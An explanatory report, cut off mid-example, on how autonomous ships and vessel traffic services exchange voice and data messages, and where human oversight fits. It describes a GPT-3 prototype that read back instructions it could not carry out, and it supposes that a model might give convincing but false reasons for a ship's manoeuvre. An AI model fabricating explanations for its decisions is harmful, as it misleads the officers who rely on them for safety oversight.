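# Communication between autonomous ships and vessel traffic services, and the case for keeping humans in the loop

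## What vessel traffic services do and what autonomous ships change

Vessel traffic services (VTS) are shore services that a government sets up to interact with ships in a defined area and respond to developing situations there. Typical areas are port approaches, narrow channels and crowded coastal waters. The VTS officer, called the VTS operator in many official documents, keeps watch from a VTS centre, following traffic on screens and speaking to ships by radio. Until recently, someone on the ship's bridge always answered. Software or people in an office on land now control some ships, so a VTS officer who calls one may reach someone who is not on board, or no one.

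Vessel traffic services grew out of radio, which let port staff talk to ships beyond hailing distance, and radar, which after the Second World War let them see ships in fog and at night. *Vessel Traffic Services*, a history by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets rules for shipping, dates the first harbour surveillance radar to Liverpool in July 1948 and the first in the United States to Long Beach in March 1950.

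### What a VTS officer sees and may do

The officer works from a traffic image, a live chart of every ship in the area. Radar supplies the echoes, and the automatic identification system (AIS), a transponder that ships carry, adds each ship's name, position, course and speed. Ships also report by radio as they enter the area, which lets the officer learn or check how deep a ship sits in the water, what cargo it carries and whether it has a defect such as faulty steering gear. The British guidance note *MGN 401 (M+F) Amendment 3 Navigation* (2022) lists what a centre should record for accident investigators, which is roughly the information the officer works with: the traffic image from all sources, radio and telephone traffic, weather and water data, and closed-circuit television. A VTS is defined by its capacity to respond to developing traffic situations. Quieter British ports may instead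 run a "local port service", which passes on berth and port information and needs neither that capacity nor a traffic image.

The legal basis is regulation V/12 of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), under which governments arrange for a VTS wherever they judge that the volume of traffic or degree of risk justifies one. They may make participation compulsory only within their territorial seas. Farther out, a VTS either relies on voluntary participation or accompanies an IMO-adopted routeing or reporting scheme.

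IMO's resolution A.1158(32), of December 2021, details how to apply the regulation. It gives a VTS three tasks: to provide timely information, to monitor and manage traffic, and to respond to developing unsafe situations. The 1997 resolution it replaced had divided the work into three "types of service". According to the *VTS Newsletter* (2022) from AMSA, the Australian regulator, these could be interpreted so broadly that they confused masters who sailed from one VTS area to another. IMO's list of standard radio phrases still uses the old headings.

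A VTS officer can send a ship information, warnings, advice and instructions that bear on its movements. Only instructions are binding, and the ship must comply with them unless it has reasons of safety or marine environmental protection not to. VTS can also manage traffic through clearances, which give a ship permission to enter an area, leave a berth or make some other stated movement. The International Organization for Marine Aids to Navigation (IALA) writes the standards for VTS. Its guideline *Provision of a VTS* (2021) adds that a centre may want ships to obtain clearance before any manoeuvre that could endanger navigation.

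The master still decides how to navigate and manoeuvre the ship. IMO set out this rule in its 1985 guidelines, in response to fears among some in shipping that the spread of VTS centres would encroach on the master's responsibility, and the 2021 resolution keeps it. IALA therefore advises that a VTS should not use bridge commands such as "Stop Engine" or "Hard to Starboard". A VTS officer may advise a ship to alter course, or instruct it to keep clear of an area, but the master decides how to use the rudder and engines to do so.

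### An ordinary exchange by voice

Most of this is still spoken over very-high-frequency (VHF) radio, on open channels that every ship nearby can hear. The wording comes from the Standard Marine Communication Phrases, a simplified English that IMO (2002) issued because crews with many first languages were misunderstanding one another. It avoids synonyms and contractions and provides one phrase for each event. A speaker can also open a message with one of eight marker words to indicate its type.

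| Marker | What follows | What it means for the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| INSTRUCTION | An order that rests on a regulation | Comply, or report the safety reason for not complying |
| ADVICE | A recommendation | Consider it carefully; the decision stays with the recipient |
| WARNING | News of a danger | Attend to it at once and decide what to do |
| INFORMATION | Observed facts | Decide what to do, if anything |
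| QUESTION | A question | Reply |
| ANSWER | The reply to a question | Expect no new question inside it |
| REQUEST | A call for something such as tugs or permission | Arrange or provide it; the marker is not for navigation |
| INTENTION | A navigational action the sender is about to take | Take note of the sender's next move |

IMO lets speakers decide whether to use message markers, but IALA considers it best practice for a VTS to always use them. It recommends that VTS officers use every marker except INTENTION, which is for the ship that is about to move.

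Suppose a container ship, the *Alder*, approaches the port of Norhaven (both invented), where ships need a traffic clearance to enter the fairway. The ship calls the centre, identifies itself and says, "REQUEST. I require permission to enter the fairway." To check how deep the ship sits in the water, the officer asks, "QUESTION. What is your present maximum draft?" The ship replies in a full sentence, "ANSWER. My present maximum draft is zero nine metres", because on a noisy channel "nine" alone could be mistaken for a speed or a channel number.

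The officer then describes the traffic: "INFORMATION. MV *Birch* will leave the container berth at one four one zero UTC." The *Alder* does not have to act on that message, but it must comply with the next one: "INSTRUCTION. Do not pass the reporting point Delta until one four three zero UTC." The *Alder* answers: "I will not pass the reporting point Delta until one four three zero UTC."

That last reply is the read-back. Under IMO's rules, a ship that accepts an instruction or advice says "I will" or "I can" and then repeats the content in full. A plain "yes" would not show whether the ship had heard the message correctly. Had the watchkeeper on the *Alder* understood 14:13 instead of 14:30, the officer would have heard the wrong time and corrected it before the ship reached Delta. The procedure also lets the master exercise the right to put safety first by refusing an instruction. If waiting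 would set the *Alder* onto a shoal, the ship answers "I cannot", repeats the instruction and gives the reason.

At 14:30 the vessel traffic services officer tells the *Alder*, "You have permission to enter the fairway, traffic clearance granted." The *Alder* announces, "INTENTION. I will enter the fairway." Another ship, the *Birch*, hears both messages because it is on the same channel. If the officer and the *Alder* exchanged data messages instead, the *Birch* might not receive this information.

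The law does not limit VTS communication to voice. IALA states that VHF is normally the primary medium but permits any other, and its *Guidelines* catalogue includes a guideline on digital VTS communications dated June 2026. IMO has also approved the VHF data exchange system (VDES), which extends AIS with two-way data messages, as an alternative to AIS. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), the new rules are expected to apply from January 2028.

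### Automated, remotely controlled and autonomous

Ships have had automatic equipment for generations. An autopilot holds the heading an officer sets, and an alarm sounds when an engine overheats. With such equipment, people on board still make the decisions, and the vessel remains a conventional ship, one that its own crew navigates. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a voluntary code in effect since July 2026, expressly states that more automation does not by itself make a ship a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS). A ship becomes one when autonomous or remotely operated technology augments or replaces functions that the crew would otherwise perform.

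In remote operation, people control some or all of a ship's functions from a remote operations centre (ROC), which may be in another port or country. In autonomous operation, the equipment determines its own control actions without human intervention, under conditions for which its makers have designed and verified it. The Code defines control actions as acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision. A system might do only the first two and leave the rest to a person, so it makes more sense to ask which of a ship's functions are autonomous than whether the ship is. The Code calls whoever or whatever performs or supervises these actions an "agent", which may be a human or software.

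A MASS still has a master. IMO states that the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when not on board. The master may therefore work from an ROC. However, *Maritime Safety at the IMO*, a report from The Nautical Institute, the professional body for mariners, notes that the master should be on board if crew or other people are. Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code* adds that a flag state may treat the ROC as a place directly associated with the ship's bridge.

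The Code defines "modes of operation" (autonomous or remotely operated, with or without persons on board) and expects a ship to change between them. A ship's approval papers have to describe the limits of each mode within a single voyage and how tasks are divided between people and systems. Trade press accounts such as gCaptain's instead describe four levels of autonomy, from decision support for an ordinary crew to a ship that decides everything without people, which suggests that each ship stays at one level.

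An invented coastal container ship, the *Cedar*, shows what this means for a VTS officer. A small crew, including the master, takes the ship from its berth through the harbour, and the officer talks to the bridge as on any ship. At the harbour mouth the crew leaves by launch. A master in the ROC now has command, and a remote operator there steers the ship through the outer channel. In open water the operator hands navigation to the software and only monitors it. Near the next port the operator takes control back, which the Code calls an override. Then the data link drops. The ship can no longer operate within the conditions of its approval, so it enters a fallback state that its designers set in advance. It might slow down and hold its position until the link returns.

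The *Cedar* has kept the same symbol and name on the officer's screen throughout, but who or what could answer a call has changed. First it was a master on the bridge, then a remote operator, then a navigation program with a person watching it, then the remote operator again, and finally perhaps only the program.

### Who is at each end of an exchange

A VTS centre could also use software to collect routine reports, propose clearances or send them. With either a person or a system at each end, four pairings are possible.

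| On the ship's side | On the VTS side | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | A master or remote operator speaks with a VTS officer |
| Person | System | A watchkeeper reports to, or receives a clearance from, VTS software |
| System | Person | Navigation software receives an instruction from a VTS officer and replies |
| System | System | Ship software sends a route and VTS software accepts or alters it |

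The two middle rows are mixed exchanges between an AI system and a person. The last is a machine-to-machine exchange, in which one system produces the messages and another interprets them, with no person composing or reading them in between. The row depends on who composes and interprets the message, which the type of ship does not determine. When a remote operator answers the radio for a ship that is steering itself, two people are talking, although the operator may have to find out from the software what the ship is about to do.

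The *Alder*'s exchange would look different in each row. Machines can easily handle a request for the ship's draft and the number sent in reply. The instruction is harder, because the ship must obey it unless a safety reason outweighs it, and someone or something has to judge whether one does. The rules were written for a master to make that judgement. If software receives the instruction, either the software must make the judgement or a person must join the exchange in time to make it.

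With a human in the loop, a decision takes effect only after a person has made or approved it. For example, VTS software drafts the clearance for the *Alder*, and the officer must approve it before it is sent. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. In this case the software sends the clearance, and the officer can revoke it. The first arrangement adds delay and requires the officer's attention for every message. The second avoids both, but the officer has only the time between the system's act and its consequences to correct a mistake. A ship at 12 knots covers about 370 metres a minute, so if the officer takes two minutes to notice a wrong clearance, the ship has already moved about 740 metres.

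The MASS Code leaves room for humans both in the loop and on the loop. According to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships*, crew on board and in the ROC should be able to understand the system's output, supervise the system, verify decisions it initiates, and intervene or override it if required. A person who verifies a decision before it takes effect would be in the loop, while one who supervises with the power to override is on the loop.

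The person could be on the ship, in the ROC or in the VTS centre. Someone on the ship can look out of the window and take the helm even when every link has failed. Someone in the ROC can override the software, but sees only what the link carries and may have other ships to monitor. IMO provides for centres that operate several MASS, and notes that adding a second ship to an ROC approved for one may mean reviewing the assumptions behind the approval. The VTS officer sees all the traffic, including the ships that a MASS might endanger, but cannot steer any of them. The Code classes VTS among "third parties", who engage with a MASS without taking part in its operation. An officer can tell a MASS to keep clear, but relies on someone or something else to make it do so.

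A requirement to keep a human in the loop is incomplete unless it specifies which exchange the person handles, where they sit, and which decision waits for their approval. A person may be indispensable when a ship has to weigh an instruction against its own safety, but unnecessary when it reports its draft. The questions are which exchanges between autonomous ships and VTS need a person, where that person should sit, and what evidence supports the answers.

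## How an autonomous ship and a VTS centre exchange messages

To exchange data, a ship and a VTS centre need a link, a format that both interpret the same way, and rules on who may send which message. Ships already have a basic data link in AIS, which can carry short messages as well as position reports.

### From AIS to VDES

Nearby ships share the AIS radio channels by taking turns to transmit in short time slots. The International Telecommunication Union's technical standard (ITU, 2010) describes AIS as an automatic, continuous system that works mainly by broadcast, so a ship reports its position to everyone in range without any action by its crew. Ships and shore stations may use AIS for other safety messages only if these do not impair its primary functions. Because every extra message takes up slots that ships may need for position reports, AIS suits brief messages better than long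 ones.

IALA's *Clearance time to enter port* describes one of these brief messages, which one AIS station addresses to another. The identity numbers of the sender and the recipient take up 30 bits each, and a 16-bit code marks the type of message so that the receiving equipment can interpret the rest. AIS does not authenticate the sender, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can broadcast a false identity or position (spoofing). A ship steered by software would have no officer on the bridge to question an odd message.

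VDES transmits data faster than AIS because it uses wider bandwidths and more advanced modulation, the method of coding data onto a radio wave, according to IMO's *Sub-Committee on Navigation, Communications and Search and Rescue (NCSR), 12th session* (2025). Ships can use it to exchange data with one another and with the shore with little crew involvement. VDES has a terrestrial part and a satellite part. VHF signals travel little farther than the horizon, so the satellites matter most to ships on the open sea, while a VTS centre can reach most ships in its area from masts on the coast.

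In May 2026, IMO admitted VDES as an alternative to AIS, adopted revised performance standards for the shipboard equipment and approved guidelines for using it. VDES adds authentication, which lets a receiver check who sent a message and so makes spoofing harder. But ships may keep using AIS after the rules take effect, which is expected on 1 January 2028, so VTS centres will have to serve ships with and without VDES for years.

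### A shared format for the data

An autonomous ship and a VTS centre need a shared understanding of what their messages mean, as well as a link to carry them. If a ship sends the time "14:00", for example, the centre needs to know whether this is when the ship will reach the edge of the VTS area or the berth, and whether the time is local or universal. A VTS officer who is unsure can ask, but two programs can interpret the time correctly only if their developers have agreed beforehand what each field means.

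The agreed standard for marine data is S-100, from the International Hydrographic Organization (IHO). IMO describes it as a way to combine depths, currents, weather and other information in one system, such as the electronic chart display on a ship's bridge. Separate specifications within the S-100 family cover particular kinds of data, such as S-421 for route plans. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published S-421 in *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2021), and it specifies only a data format. It grew out of RTZ, an earlier route format that, according to IHO's *Best Practice for writing guidelines*, came from a project on sea traffic management. S-212, which IALA is still drafting, covers information from VTS.

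IALA's *Service Specification for VTS Traffic Clearance* (2024) uses part of S-212 and shows how the format makes a time such as "14:00" unambiguous. One field must contain a subject from a fixed list, which has separate entries for arrival at the berth ("Arrival Berth") and arrival at the VTS area ("Arrival Vtsarea"). The time must include its time zone, preferably universal time.

SECOM, another IEC standard, provides a secure way to exchange this data between ship and shore. It covers the interfaces, the security measures and the means of finding a service, and works with any kind of content, according to IEC's *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2022). IALA's *Service Design for VTS* (2025) applies it to traffic clearances. The sender signs each message with a digital certificate, so the recipient can check who sent it and whether anyone has altered it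 on the way. A valid signature does not show that the ship's plan is sensible or that a person has seen it.

The clearance design uses ordinary internet protocols, so a ship needs an internet connection. Because the ship's receiving address must always be reachable, it is typically on a server ashore, and the equipment on board collects messages from there. No rule requires ships to have an internet connection, according to *NCSR 13* (2026), an American Bureau of Shipping briefing on an IMO meeting that June.

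### Sharing the route

A VTS centre can judge a request for clearance only if it knows where the ship intends to go and when. IALA therefore wants ships to share their route plans, or just an arrival or departure time if they cannot. IALA's *Service Specification for VTS* (2025) covers route exchange and lists it among the core ways future MASS could communicate their intentions.

The ship sends its waypoints, its expected arrival time at each one, and how far it may stray to either side on each leg. It also sends its identity, an edition number and the status "planned". The service checks that the format is valid and automatically returns a receipt. Software at the centre can then check the route against water depth, overhead clearance, prohibited areas and mandatory traffic lanes. In IALA's usual sequence, the VTS system sends back the status "acknowledged" only after a VTS officer has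 considered the other traffic and marked the route "ok".

An officer who wants a change can send the route back as "recommended", with different waypoints or times. The mariner then edits the ship's own plan and sends it again. If the officer sees a problem but has no alternative, the centre returns the affected part of the route with a description of the problem. When the ship sets out, its chart display sends the route once more with the status "used for monitoring". The VTS system compares this version with the one the centre last acknowledged and alerts the officer if they differ.

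IALA assigns route planning to a mariner, and approval to the mariner and master. On a MASS, people in the ROC could do both. Navigation software could also plan the route and the master could approve it, which would keep a human in the loop on the ship's side. But IALA also provides for sending routes to automated services, with the same format requirements as for routes sent to VTS staff. The format would therefore not show that the VTS officer or the mariner was no longer involved.

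The same status can also mean different things. A VTS centre sends "acknowledged" when it accepts a route. A ship that declines a request for its route may reply with an empty route, which IALA also gives the status "acknowledged". An officer would probably see from the missing waypoints that the ship had declined, but a program needs a rule for this case.

### One traffic clearance, message by message

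Suppose the *Cedar*, the invented container ship that can navigate by software, is heading for a berth in Norhaven. Its system looks up the port's clearance service in an online registry and tests the connection. If the service does not respond and the registry lists no newer address, the ship has to try again later or ask for clearance by voice. Once the ship connects, the exchange might run as follows, using the fields and statuses in IALA's December 2024 edition.

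| Time (UTC) | Sender | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | *Cedar* | Requested | Arrive at the berth at 14:00, or up to 10 minutes later |
| 12:05 | VTS centre | Requested | Arrive at the berth at 15:00, or up to 10 minutes earlier |
| 12:07 | *Cedar* | Confirmed | Arrive at the berth at 15:00, or up to 10 minutes earlier |
| 13:00 | VTS centre | Denied, with Required | Berth arrival withdrawn; go to a stated anchorage position for 15:00 |
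| 13:01 | *Cedar* | Confirmed | Go to the stated anchorage position for 15:00 |

The first message is a request, which has a unique number and identifies the ship or its port call. It gives the subject ("Arrival Berth"), the time, the permitted window, the berth and the status "Requested". The ship can add its draught, its height above the water and a comment. A remote operator could fill in the message, or the navigation software could take the time from its route plan and send the message automatically. Immediately afterwards, the ship's system subscribes to replies about this clearance. IALA wants the subscription to happen without user input.

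Another field, "reportedBy", is harder to fill in when software sends the request. IALA intends it to record, for audits, the person who sends the message, and allows a centre to reject messages that omit it. The *Cedar*'s operator would have to decide whether to enter the master, whoever is on watch in the ROC, or the navigation system. After an accident, that entry could be the only part of the message that indicates whether a person was involved in sending it.

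The sender of a message can get two receipts before any answer, one showing that the message has arrived and the other that the recipient has opened it. IALA requires systems to ask for both, and distinguishes them from a response to the request. It strongly recommends that the VTS officer's screen show when a ship has received a message and when it has opened it. The officer learns more from these receipts than from silence on a radio channel. But if a program opens the message, the second receipt shows only that the program has processed it.

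The centre must check that the *Cedar* has enough space and time, given the other ships, any obstructions, the regulations and the weather. The ship and the centre exchange no messages during this check. An officer can do it by eye, software can propose a result for the officer to approve, or software can do it alone. IALA leaves the choice open, stating that digital communication can work with people involved or in fully automated processes. The reply does not show which method the centre used, unless the centre states it in "reportedBy" or in a comment.

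**Grant, counter-proposal or refusal.** If 14:00 had suited the centre, it would have sent the details back with the status "Confirmed", a new message number and the number of the request it was answering. The *Cedar* would not have had to reply, so the officer would have received only the "opened" receipt, with no read-back to check.

In the example, another ship needs the berth until shortly before 15:00, so the centre proposes a later time. A counter-proposal has the same status as a request, "Requested", because the two sides are still discussing the clearance. The *Cedar* can accept it, propose another time or cancel, and there can be several rounds of proposals. Nothing takes effect until one side sends "Confirmed". An authority that wanted a human in the loop could therefore let software handle the proposals and require an officer, a master or both to approve the "Confirmed" message.

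The centre could also have refused with the status "Denied", which only a VTS centre can send. The data model has no field for the reason, but the centre can give it in the comment, which IALA says is meant for human readers. A remote operator who reads "tug unavailable until 16:00" knows to ask for a time after that, but navigation software would have to interpret the free text or request one time after another.

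IALA's claim that digital communication works "without the risk for misunderstanding" is plausible for misheard numbers, but less so for the procedure, on which its own documents differ. Under the clearance specification, a ship that receives "Denied" must either modify its request within the same conversation or cancel it. Under the design of April 2025, the "opened" receipt is a sufficient response, and the ship should then submit a new request unless it changes its route and cancels. It is also unclear how a successful negotiation ends. In the specification's written steps, the centre sends permission after the ship accepts the proposed time, but the sample messages end with the ship's acceptance. A watchkeeper could resolve this with a short call, but a program will follow its developers' interpretation of the text, so one ship might proceed where another would wait.

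**Amendment.** At 13:00 an emergency in the port means the *Cedar* must go to an anchorage. The centre replies to the confirmed clearance with a single message in two parts. One part withdraws the berth with the status "Denied", and the other sets out the new movement with the status "Required", which IALA reserves for VTS centres in exceptional situations. An officer can send such a message to some or all ships with an open clearance. Ships without an open clearance do not receive it, so the officer has to contact them another way, such as by voice.

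The "Required" status resembles the spoken INSTRUCTION, which a ship can refuse by radio with "I cannot", but none of the five statuses expresses a refusal. The *Cedar* could send a new request or cancel the clearance, and could give its reason in the comment. If the anchorage were too shallow, that crucial fact would again be in free text, and a VTS system that processed only the other fields would register only a request for a different place.

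**Expiry and closing.** IALA has no status for an expired clearance. If the *Cedar* misses its window, its last message still reads "Confirmed", and the systems at both ends have to work out from the clock that the time has passed. IALA therefore wants the times in the different systems to agree. If a centre wanted an officer to deal with late ships, its own software would have to alert the officer. When the movement is over, the ship's system ends the subscription without needing a person. If it tries to end the subscription before the cleared time without cancelling first, the service must return an error.

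If the *Cedar* later moves from the anchorage to the berth, it requests the departure and the arrival in one message. Both parts must have the same status throughout, so the centre cannot let the ship leave the anchorage while its berth is still under discussion.

All these messages go to the ship concerned. IALA requires the service to keep each ship from receiving messages meant for others, so the *Birch*, waiting to leave the same berth, gets no information about the *Cedar*'s new plan unless the centre provides it.

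### Software that speaks on the radio

IALA suggests digital exchange for the parts of traffic management that are not time-critical. Urgent matters stay on VHF voice, and so do clearances when the data service is down. A MASS therefore needs a way to answer spoken calls. The simplest is to relay the radio to the ROC, where an operator listens and replies. The alternative is software that carries on the conversation itself.

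Such software has to pick out the calls that concern its own ship, turn the sound into text, and work out whether each call is a question, a warning or an instruction. It then has to get an answer from the navigation system, put it into words and speak it. The message markers would help it classify calls, and the read-back would let the officer notice its recognition errors.

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by the word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaces, drops or inserts, divided by the number spoken. This rate can mislead in VTS because it counts every word equally. "INSTRUCTION. Do not pass the reporting point Delta until one four three zero UTC" has 14 words. If the software misses "the", the error rate is about 7 per cent and no harm results. If it misses "not", the error rate is the same, but the ship receives the opposite instruction. A useful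 test would count errors in times, places, ship names and negations separately, and record how many were caught at read-back.

A language model could answer questions on the ship's behalf. Hodne and Skåden (2022) built a prototype with GPT-3, an early large language model, for their master's thesis at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, *Automation Transparency For Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships Through Conversational User Interfaces*. They gave the model written descriptions of an autonomous ship's surroundings and guidelines for maritime communication, and people could ask the ship about its status, decisions and planned actions. The prototype was a web application with a press-to-talk function, which they proposed as a replacement for the radio. They also designed a failsafe switch for urgent calls.

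Nine officers, some from ships and others from VTS, tried it in scenarios that included an adaptation of the collision between *Scot Carrier* and *Karin Høj*. Hodne and Skåden concluded that users could gain a "perceived sense of situational awareness" from one-to-one conversations with the ship. That perception may be mistaken, because a fluent answer can leave an officer feeling well informed even when it is wrong, and a usability test with nine people cannot establish how often that would happen. Language models have also improved greatly since 2022, so the thesis is better evidence of what officers might want to ask an autonomous ship than of how well a current model would answer.

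Fewer VHF channels are available for speech than in the past, and ABS reports that this has led to congestion in busy waters. In June 2026 an IMO sub-committee agreed a scheme for moving VHF voice gradually from analogue to digital. The classification society DNV gives an indicative timetable in its summary, *The IMO sub-committee on navigation, communications, search and rescue (NCSR 13)* (2026). IMO would develop the rules and standards from 2028 to 2031, and ships and shore stations would replace their equipment from 2032 to 2045. Channels 06, 13, 16, 75 and 76 would remain analogue to protect distress and safety calls.

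Digital voice changes how the radio carries speech, but it does not turn an instruction into fields that a navigation program can read. A MASS would still need an operator or speech software to take part in voice exchanges, and would also have to handle analogue calls for as long as those channels remain.

Some routine speech may disappear. ABS describes a draft change to the reporting system in the Strait of Bonifacio, between Corsica and Sardinia. Ships would report mainly through SafeSeaNet, a European web-based system, and use VHF voice only to confirm that they have entered the area. These reports contain known facts in a known order, so they are among the easier exchanges to hand over to software.

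### How far each part has come

A ship can already send its position by AIS and talk to a VTS officer on analogue VHF. Most of what it would need to negotiate by data is less developed.

| Part | Stage in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| AIS and analogue VHF voice | In service |
| VDES as an alternative to AIS | Adopted by IMO; rules expected in force in January 2028 |
| S-421 route format and SECOM | Published standards |
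| Chart displays that use S-100 | Voluntary since January 2026; mandatory for new installations from January 2029 |
| S-212 format for VTS information | Draft |
| Route exchange with VTS | Specified; version 1.2 approved by IALA's VTS committee in September 2026 |
| Traffic clearance by data | Specified; version 1.6 approved by the same committee in September 2026 |
| Digital VHF voice | Proposed; transition scheme due before IMO's Maritime Safety Committee in December 2026 |
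| Language model that answers for a ship | Proposed; tried as a student prototype in 2022 |

IALA's *Documents to be approved* (2026) explains that committee members receive a document with a deadline, and that those who do not comment count as approving it. The committee's approval therefore does not show that a specification has been tested. IALA gave the December 2024 clearance specification and the April 2025 route specification the status "Ready for testing", and called the design for sending clearances over SECOM "Provisional". That design still contained an editor's note about deciding which receipts a system should request, although another passage already required both.

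IMO's guidance on route exchange is also a draft, which its Maritime Safety Committee will consider in December 2026. ABS notes that, under this guidance, sharing a route is voluntary and does not replace any report a ship must make. So a VTS centre could receive a full digital route from one ship and only a spoken arrival time from another.

The specifications are still changing. The meeting papers in IALA's *VTS* (2025) include findings on route exchange from Fintraffic VTS, which runs Finland's vessel traffic services, and a plan for a test site from KRISO, a Korean ship research institute. IALA's *Committee* (2026) lists an update to S-212 that KRISO and the Korea Coast Guard submitted a year later. At that session the committee also approved a proposal to amend S-100. A shipbuilder who programs a MASS to the current texts will probably have to update its software, and VTS centres may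 for a time receive messages from ships that follow different editions.

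## How an exchange between an AI system and a VTS officer can fail

A ship and a VTS centre that follow different editions of a specification can exchange valid messages but end up with different plans. In many failures between an AI system and a VTS officer, every message would similarly arrive and each side would answer, but nobody would notice that the two sides meant different things or that time was running out. Evidence about such failures comes from message design, accidents between crewed ships, and small trials with simulators and prototypes. It can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would occur.

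### One message, two meanings

Misunderstandings also occur when both speakers are human. The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 324 (M+F) Amendment 2* (2022), a guidance note on marine radio, describes two ships approaching each other in fog. One ship called for a "red to red" passing, port side to port side, and the other acknowledged. The caller, whose English was poor, had meant starboard to starboard. Neither crew monitored the other ship's movements effectively, and the ships collided.

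Software adds steps at which the meaning of a message can change. A ship's officer who tested Hodne and Skåden's prototype, in which GPT-3 spoke for an autonomous ship, advised against a course of 250 degrees. The speech recognition wrote "2250", and the language model replied that it would change course to 2250. Courses only go up to 360 degrees, and the reply also treated the officer's objection as a recommendation. Another officer asked for a passing distance of 0.3 nautical miles, and the system replied that it would keep a distance of 70.3.

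A simple range check would reject both figures. It would not catch the software recording an officer's 0.3 as 0.8, because a ship might well pass at that distance. The read-back can still expose the error if the officer compares it with the original request and does not just listen for a familiar reply.

Data fields prevent mishearing, but two parties can still define a field differently. A centre might ask for a ship's draught, meaning its current draught, while the ship's software sends the figure someone entered before departure. If the ship has since taken on ballast, it sits deeper than the message indicates, and the centre may clear it into water that is too shallow.

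The AI system can also be on the shore side. *VTS-LLM* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model assistant that turns a VTS officer's question into a database query and returns the ships most likely to be at risk. The researchers report that it outperformed general-purpose models and models specialised in database queries on questions phrased as commands, in operational language and in formal prose. But if an officer asks which ships are "too close" to an anchorage, the query needs a specific distance that the officer has not given. If the software uses a smaller distance than the officer had in mind, the list can omit a ship without any sign of the omission. This failure is plausible but not demonstrated, because the study compared models on prepared queries and did not measure how often an officer would notice a wrong answer.

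### Receipt, understanding and action

A read-back between people is good evidence that an instruction will be followed, because the person who repeats it has heard it and usually also directs the ship. In software, one component may conduct the conversation while another steers. An officer asked the GPT-3 prototype to change to channel 80, and it agreed, although it had no radio. The officer thought it might have changed channel behind the scenes. A VTS officer told it to slow down and meet another ship south of a named rock. It repeated the instruction and added a speed of 4 knots, which satisfied him, although the prototype controlled no ship. A finished system could also repeat an instruction without following it if its conversation software failed to pass the instruction to the component that steers.

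| What the officer receives | What it establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery receipt | The message reached the ship's system | Nothing and nobody may have interpreted it |
| Read-back | The conversation software recorded the words | The navigation software may not have the instruction |
| Revised route from the navigation software | The plan has changed | The ship may be unable to follow the plan |
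| Movement on radar | The ship is turning or slowing | It may be doing so for another reason, or may stop too soon |

CHIRP, a British confidential incident-reporting programme for seafarers, advises crews who agree a manoeuvre by radio to assume that the other ship has not acted until they see it manoeuvre. A VTS officer can apply the same rule to a MASS, but a large ship responds slowly, so the officer may get this confirmation late.

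Messages can also cross. *The Role of VTS Operators in New Maritime Safety Situations* (Baldauf, Kitada and Froholdt, 2023) describes a simulator exercise in which working VTS officers dealt with a ship supposedly controlled from a remote centre. One officer believed that both sides had agreed on what the ship would do, and guessed afterwards that an order to alter course had probably already been on its way to the ship. If so, each message was reasonable when sent, and the problem was their order. A system can reduce this risk by requiring each new instruction to identify the one it replaces and by reporting which instruction the ship is carrying out.

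### Who is deciding

An officer who gets a clear answer from a MASS still needs to know whether it came from whoever controls the ship. Suppose one ROC is handing control of the *Cedar*, the invented container ship, to another. The officer tells the first centre to keep the ship north of a buoy, and an operator there reads the instruction back correctly. A minute later the second centre takes over with a route it loaded before the call, and the ship heads south of the buoy.

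This example is hypothetical, but an officer in Baldauf and colleagues' simulator did keep wondering what the remotely controlled ship was doing and whether it had lost its link. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) identifies handovers and emergencies as the stages where unsafe actions by human operators cluster. This finding is based on an analysis of hazards, not a count of accidents.

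IALA's draft guideline *VTS Interaction with a Mix of Conventional, Automated and Autonomous Ships* (2024) would have the VTS system display who commands each ship at any moment and how to reach them. The officer would also know when more than one ROC may control a ship. IALA's council did not approve the draft, but the objection reported in IALA's *Update on additional guidance on interaction between VTS and participating ships* (2025) is that one combined guideline would be better than one per committee.

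An earlier working paper, IALA's *Implications of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships from a VTS Perspective* (2022), proposes that a VTS should be able to ask a remote centre to retake control of a fully autonomous ship. The officer would then have a person to deal with, but the handover would come when something may already be going wrong.

### What the ship intends, and why

When a watchkeeper's plan is unclear, a VTS officer can ask what the ship will do, why, and what would change the plan. Software can answer the first question without answering the other two. One ship's officer repeatedly asked the GPT-3 prototype why it was changing course. Each time it replied that it was on a collision course and needed to avoid a collision. He understood the turn only after asking about the ship's destination. The model could not give a better reason because Hodne and Skåden had not included one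 in the description of the situation they wrote for it.

A more capable model might give a convincing but false reason for the ship's turn, which would be worse. The language model that explains a decision may not be the software that made it, so its explanation is a guess unless the navigation software passes on its actual reasons. Those reasons can be hard to obtain. Zhang and colleagues note that complex models such as neural networks make decisions opaque to both remote operators and nearby seafarers. They recommend that a system present its decision, its reasoning and the alternatives, with displays that link a manoeuvre to the relevant collision rule. They also propose adjusting the amount of explanation to the operator's state, since a full account could overload someone who has only seconds to act.

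Their search terms covered remote operators but not vessel traffic services, and a VTS officer probably needs a different explanation than a remote operator does. An officer in Baldauf and colleagues' simulator wanted to know which criteria the remote centre used, such as the minimum passing distance it would accept. A shared route gives the ship's intended track and times, but not its minimum passing distance or the conditions under which it would abandon the route. The ship would have to send those another way.

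### The distance a delay uses up

A correct and well-explained message can arrive too late. Suppose the *Cedar* is moving at 10 knots, one nautical mile from a narrow channel, when its software requests permission to enter. The officer takes 90 seconds to notice the request and propose a later time. Meanwhile, the ship covers 10 × 90 ÷ 3,600 = 0.25 nautical miles. The software immediately proposes another time, and the officer takes another 90 seconds to answer. The ship is now half a nautical mile from the channel.

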